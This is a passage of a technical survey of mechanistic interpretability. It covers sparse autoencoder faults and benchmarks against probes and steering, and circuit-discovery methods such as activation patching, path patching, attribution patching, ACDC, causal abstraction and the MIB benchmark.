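A crosscoder extends the SAE design by using one shared dictionary to reconstruct activations from several layers at once, or from two different models. When applied to several layers, it can show that a feature persists from layer to layer, whereas separate SAEs would each find their own copy. When applied to two models, it can show which features they share and which only one has, for example when one model is a further-trained version of the other. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their checks on crosscoders and don't claim that their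 numbers would carry over.

### Known faults

The first fault is feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for countries, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has separate latents for Japan, France and so on. Neither is obviously wrong, but the list of features depends on how many latents the researcher chose.

Larger dictionaries don't reliably find basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which break down the directions of another SAE's latents, and split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest either looking for basic units with other methods or choosing an SAE size that suits the task.

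In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate where a more specific one does. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions the example of a latent for words starting with L that stays inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty encourages folding a general feature into a more specific latent. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent's direction is instead a blend of the two, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, and the penalty drops to 1.41λ. A penalty that counts active latents drops from two to one. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favors the blend. Someone using the "starts with L"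 latent as a detector then finds that it inexplicably fails to activate on words like "lion".

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of every activation. At 160 active latents, the best-reconstructing SAE that Korznikov and colleagues describe explained 85% of the variation in activations, and the missing 15% isn't necessarily noise. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, once on the original activations and once on an SAE's reconstructions. With the reconstructions, AUC was about 0.002 lower on prompts similar to the training data and 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompts. So the discarded part included information that helps detect harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts.

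The fault most damaging to the original hope is that the dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Since latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

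Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in testing. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer, often non-English words. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap between SAEs trained from different random seeds depends on their design and training. It was higher with longer training and with the older ReLU type. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap. It fell with larger dictionaries, which researchers want. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way, among many, of dividing up the activations. Google DeepMind also told them that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement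 between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared starting point.

None of this shows whether an SAE finds the right features, because nobody knows what the right features of a language model are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, which shows that an SAE could find the features in this data.

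When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is a problem for researchers who want to use sparse autoencoders to find rare behaviours. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, which real features are not. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder still, but they didn't test that in this experiment.

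### Comparisons with ordinary probes

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, and many researchers hoped that SAEs would improve probes. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activation values, so it might need less data and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

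Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have been unfair, so "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" simulated a practitioner who chooses one method per task using separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful benefit when there were very few training examples or very unequal numbers of the two answers. For deliberately wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data, the paper compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe generally did worse.

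One of their side experiments shows how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added competing attention probes, which can also read the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a pattern of promising SAE results disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong alternative. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement from older to newer ones.

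Smith and colleagues had the same hope and tested it on one task with practical value, detecting harmful intent in a user's request. The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, some of them disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). The final test used other datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous-sounding text.

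An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on this test. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could fit it but lost accuracy on the new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

After these and similar results elsewhere, the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but no longer expected them to transform the field. They saw some promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size and seem to reduce absorption considerably.

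Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs break activations down correctly. If that idea about classifiers is false, even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise. He also doesn't regard a linear probe as interpretability when it is used only as a classifier, and he thinks its success shows that the task didn't need interpretability.

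Another commenter in that discussion pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would look inaccurate on this test, even though it would better predict the model's behavior.

I think this last point limits what the probing results can show about explanation. They are still strong evidence about detection, and a linear probe is the right starting point for anyone with labelled examples of what they want to detect.

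### Comparisons with prompting and other steering methods

Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and 72 ordinary responses served as the contrast. The model then answered general instructions while a method steered it towards the concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

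The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets 0 overall, even though it mentions the concept.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). SAEs did worse than the difference-of-means direction, both at steering and at detecting concepts in text.

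The list of concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent of its own. This didn't necessarily favour SAEs, because if a label was wrong, the SAE lost points for failing to produce a concept its latent had never represented.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels explain much of the result. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also discarded latents with little measurable effect on the output and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining one. With these changes, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as prompting.

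They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Their method kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so it shows how well good latents can steer, but not how often a concept that someone wants has a good latent. It also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs. But Jørgensen and Hansen have a point that prompting is an unfair competitor, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

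Steering can achieve its aim and still reduce a model's general performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening latents linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several general benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Before 2025, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations and how easily a language model could label their latents. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and others published in 2025, combined a wider range of tests into one standard set. The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs can "interpret" transformers whose weights are still random, which raised the worry that an SAE could score well on such tests without learning anything about the model.

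Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead made parts of the SAE random. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

One of their tests, from a benchmark called RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact without changing another. The experimenter replaces some of the latents at the word "Paris" with their values from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

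| Version of the SAE | Variation explained (JumpReLU) | Fact-editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Labels showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.88 in the version whose decoder stayed near its random start and 0.90 in the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The probing test hardly distinguished the versions. The best single latent scored 0.70 with either a trained or a random decoder, and 0.65 with a random encoder. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

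Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as random baselines matching trained SAEs, which overstates most of the results in the table. The versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, and the version that matched could still learn. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction would reflect a great deal of learning.

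Their narrower conclusion is better supported. They argue that a good score on these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and that anyone proposing a new design should report how much it improves on the random versions. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it or produce it. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because a probe can use the activation directly, while the SAE's reconstruction contains less information. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept. Someone who asks what makes people click on a headline has no concept to train a probe on, but an SAE can supply thousands of candidates.

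Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about texts. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole headlines, selects the latents that best predict how many readers clicked, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The researcher can check it by marking which headlines express surprise, without using the SAE again. A latent that misses some cases would make a detector unreliable, but here it leads at worst to a hypothesis that fails its test.

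The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Rajiv Movva, who co-led the position paper, also led this work, so an independent comparison would be useful. Other groups have used SAEs in a similar way to compare models by their outputs. One group found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts.

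Most of these successes are discoveries about texts, and the SAE could have come from a different model than the one under study. Smith and colleagues made the same observation about their own best result with SAEs. While preparing their data, they noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Peng and colleagues do give an example about a model's internals, Anthropic's work on how Claude plans a rhyme, but it relied on transcoders, a related kind of network.

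Discovery with SAEs also needs strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The most useful latents responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe for the same task on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. They do see one advantage for SAEs, which is that an SAE can show many cues separately, while a probe combines every cue it uses into a single direction.

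Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are most promising when researchers can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies, and it used gender as a cue. They removed that cue by deleting gender-related latents, using only examples in which gender predicted profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still thinks the approach could matter when the unwanted concept doesn't correspond to particular words.

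One comparison suggests that the benefit of SAEs varies greatly even within one type of task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) compares SAE features with ordinary dense vectors for matching items written in different formal languages. For matches between Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and three other proof languages, SAE features raised the score by 0.034, 0.141 and 0.303. For seven programming languages, the change ranged from -0.058 to +0.007, and a baseline that compared the text itself beat SAE features on all seven.

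## How is a circuit found and tested?

Probes and SAEs can show what a model represents, but not which parts of the model use that information to produce an answer. To find those parts, called a circuit, researchers change one activation at a time and measure the effect on the output. They then disable the rest of the model and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

### Activation patching

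Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

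1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value stored in the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the replaced activation carries something about the landmark that affects the answer.

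The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovered fraction is then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the third run for every head and MLP layer shows where in the model the difference between the two prompts matters.

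In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on that sum. A head that adds 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute. The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run it strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that only damages the model shrinks the difference and looks like a partial recovery. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage.

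Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above denoising. In noising, the experimenter does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two can give different answers. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B:

| The output needs | Restoring only A in the corrupted run | Corrupting only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
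| Either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising alone would miss A when the model needs both components, and noising alone would miss it when either component is enough.

### Ablation and the choice of corruption

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average over many prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Using the average keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.

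Both kinds of ablation affect everything a component does. An activation at "Colosseum" may carry the language of the prompt, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Patching lets the experimenter vary one of these and keep the others fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that handle the landmark, or from an Italian version of the original prompt to find the parts that handle the language.

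A patching result therefore only concerns the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when the subject was replaced. Across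 various settings, the noise peak was two to five times as high.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside the range of activations it normally handles, though they don't claim that the results obtained with noise are wrong. In a different task, noise made one head in the first layer appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They recommend replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise.

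### Induction heads

The simplest well-known circuit in language models is the induction mechanism, which needs two attention heads in different layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model should continue with "ley".

At the first "ley", a head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token, "Durs", into the residual stream. At the second "Durs", the induction head attends to the first "ley", because the stream there records that "Durs" came just before it, and raises the logit of "ley". Without the earlier head, the stream at "ley" would contain nothing about the preceding token, so the induction head couldn't do this.

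To test whether a head does this, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens, then repeat it. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them. If the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit, it is responding to the repetition itself.

### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

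They started at the output and worked backwards using path patching. Ordinary patching changes an activation for every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it through another head. Path patching changes the activation only along chosen connections. For example, the experimenter can pass a head's corrupted output to the final logits while all other heads keep their outputs from the clean run.

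Patching the direct paths to the logits showed that three heads strongly favoured "Mary". On average, these heads directed 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they multiplied the residual stream at various names by the weights that determine what each head copies. The same name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

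They then patched paths into these name mover heads, to find out what makes them attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and repeated the process for the heads they found. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
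| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Make the name movers pay less attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

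The circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. The information about the repetition is mostly about where the first "John" is, not which name it is. Induction heads are known for copying, but here they contribute to this position signal. Wang and colleagues don't know why the model has heads that work against the right answer, but they speculate that these heads make it less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

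"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit in three ways. The test of faithfulness measures whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The paper replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

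A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two separate mechanisms that each suffice, a circuit containing only one of them would pass the faithfulness test. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares how well each still performs. If the model has a second mechanism outside the circuit, removing the first makes the circuit fail while the model still works. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But it is not complete, because when they searched for the worst set, they found one that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's total difference.

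A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. Wang and colleagues tested each head by looking for a situation in which removing it made a difference, if necessary after removing others first. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

A fourth check was to predict a mistake the model would make. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

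Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers untouched throughout. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but disabling all of these layers together left the model unable to do the task. The attention heads are therefore only part of the explanation, though this is still among the most detailed accounts of a behaviour in a real language model.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They suggest that the model learned this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, but they didn't test this explanation.

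In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named such self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Citing that work, Heimersheim and Nanda report that later components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and other components add an extra 1.4 when it is removed, ablation measures an effect of only 0.6. A researcher who ranks heads by ablation would put this head below one that adds 0.7 and has no backup.

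Path patching is less vulnerable because it can keep the other heads at their original values, so they don't respond to the change. This is how the name movers were first identified. The small drop after ablation is still a correct measure of how the model performs without these heads, while the large direct effect measures what they contribute when they are present.

### Modular addition

Researchers can currently explain a language model's behavior only on selected tasks. They can explain a small network more completely when it has a single task. In 2023, for example, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, that is, how it finds the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

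The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. On an ordinary clock, which works modulo 12, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, one adds 270 and 150 degrees to get 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using the school formulas

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

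For 270 and 150 degrees, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60 degrees. The right answer, 2, scores 1, and 3 scores 0.87.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, so the right answer would barely stand out. The network solves this by using several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. On the clock, for example, a second circle could place consecutive hours 150 degrees apart. The right answer then scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2, while no other answer totals more than 1.

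The network used five such frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found their sines and cosines in its representations of the two numbers, and products of those sines and cosines in its neurons. When they removed the five frequencies from the output, performance collapsed, but removing everything else did no harm.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching becomes too expensive in larger models because each activation needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to calculate slopes. The estimate for an activation a is

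(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Here L is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂a is its slope in the clean run. The formula assumes that L keeps changing at this rate as a moves from its clean value to its corrupted one.

This works poorly when the activation feeds into a function that is flat in one region and steep in another. Attention weights are a common case. Suppose a head's weight on some token is σ(s), where σ is the function from the section on probes and the score s is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.00034, so the estimated change is 0.00034 × (−10) = −0.0034, about 260 times too small.

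Estimates also go wrong when large effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.0 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the subtracted amount by 10% gives an estimate of 0.01.

In both cases, researchers may overlook a component that matters. Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the model. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the estimate while blocking the slope through one layer at a time, then average the sizes of the results. They recommend using the estimates as a filter and checking the highest-ranked components with real patching. This check catches false alarms but not components the filter missed.

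Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the attention example, five evenly spaced values of s from 8 to −2 give an average slope of 0.078 and an estimate of −0.78, much closer to −0.88. Relevance patching replaces the slope with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares this method with integrated gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that includes curvature as well as slope.

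### Automated search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the clean signal with a corrupted one and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently.

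On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small tends to complete the year with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC is less reliable than this suggests. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it tested the edges changed the result. Redundancy also causes problems for any search that noises one edge at a time. If either of two edges is enough on its own, the search can remove the first one it tests without loss, and will then keep the other as essential.

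ACDC also needs at least one run per edge. Edge attribution patching applies the slope estimate to every edge at once and keeps the edges with the highest scores. A third approach learns a mask, which assigns each edge a number that determines how far to replace its signal. Training rewards masks that remove many edges while preserving the predictions. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges. A single trained program found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small and for one more that it had not seen in training.

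Edge attribution with integrated gradients now works on models larger and newer than GPT-2. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to study how Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B represent whether something is alive. For each model, the search increased the number of edges until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the logit difference. A circuit's parts can also be learned features rather than heads and layers.

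These methods automate only part of the work. They usually need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which are easy to make from a template but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, much harder to make for natural text or tasks with several steps. They also return a list of edges without an explanation, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of the work of finding out what the components compute.

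Even the faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks instead of one because the ranking of two search methods can reverse depending on whether activations are replaced with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses and look for the algorithm's variables in the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

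*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one, as people learn to do at school. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Running the school algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32. The experimenter makes the same swap in the language model by replacing the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the other prompt. If the model also answers 32, this supports the hypothesis. Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention, and the share of prompt pairs on which the model's output matches the algorithm's after the swap is the interchange intervention accuracy.

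The carry need not have a neuron or a head of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a direction, or several at right angles to one another, that would make the swap work. For a single direction r of length 1, the swap is

h' = h + (r·h_other − r·h)r

where h is the activation for 17 + 25 and h_other the one for 30 + 47. This is the same edit as clamping an SAE latent, but the new value comes from another prompt. DAS starts with a random r and adjusts it by training until the model's answers match those of the algorithm as often as possible.

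Because DAS trains on the effect of the swap, it can't select information that is present but doesn't affect the answer, as a probe might. But it needs a hypothesis and many labelled prompt pairs, and because it searches for a direction that makes the swap succeed, it can find one that works for reasons other than the hypothesis. Testing the direction on new pairs reduces this risk.

### A common benchmark

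Most of these methods first appeared with their own tests, usually on one or two tasks, which made them hard to compare. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests them on the same tasks, models and prompt pairs. It has one track for finding circuits and one for finding variables.

The main tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC test. The variables track also includes RAVEL, the test of editing facts about cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. There is also a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check an answer against it.

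The circuit track measures faithfulness as a recovered fraction f, with the fully ablated model as the corrupted run. It measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so a method can't do well by choosing a convenient size. One score averages f, which favors circuits that do the task well. The other averages the distance between f and 1, which favors circuits that behave like the model. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, it does better on the first score but worse on the second.

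The table shows the second score, for which 0 is best. Its last two rows come from a later competition.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
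| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average of four methods (later) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Selection of stable edges (later) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients did best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching sometimes did much worse than methods that only approximate it. On the model with a known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at picking out the right edges, where guessing should give about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

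In the variables track, DAS did best. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that stores the position of the right answer. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the swaps worked 77% of the time with DAS, 66% with selected neurons and 58% with selected SAE latents. (They use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector.) SAE latents were generally no better than neurons on the other tasks either. DAS has an advantage here because it alone learns its directions from the hypothesis, which SAE training doesn't use.

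No method produced convincing evidence of a carry. DAS reached 54% in Llama, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. These models may not carry the one, or they may represent the carry in a way that no set of directions captures.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark later that year. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores of several search methods. Another removed edges that helped on some examples and hurt on others. Both teams did as well as the earlier methods or slightly better, but neither won on both scores, and they left many combinations of model and task untested.

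The gains in the variables track were larger, though only one team entered. It added non-linear functions to DAS, and in Llama the swaps for a city's country worked 70% of the time, up from 58%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. The simpler of the team's two designs did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues call for further controls.

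## What do attribution graphs show about large language models?

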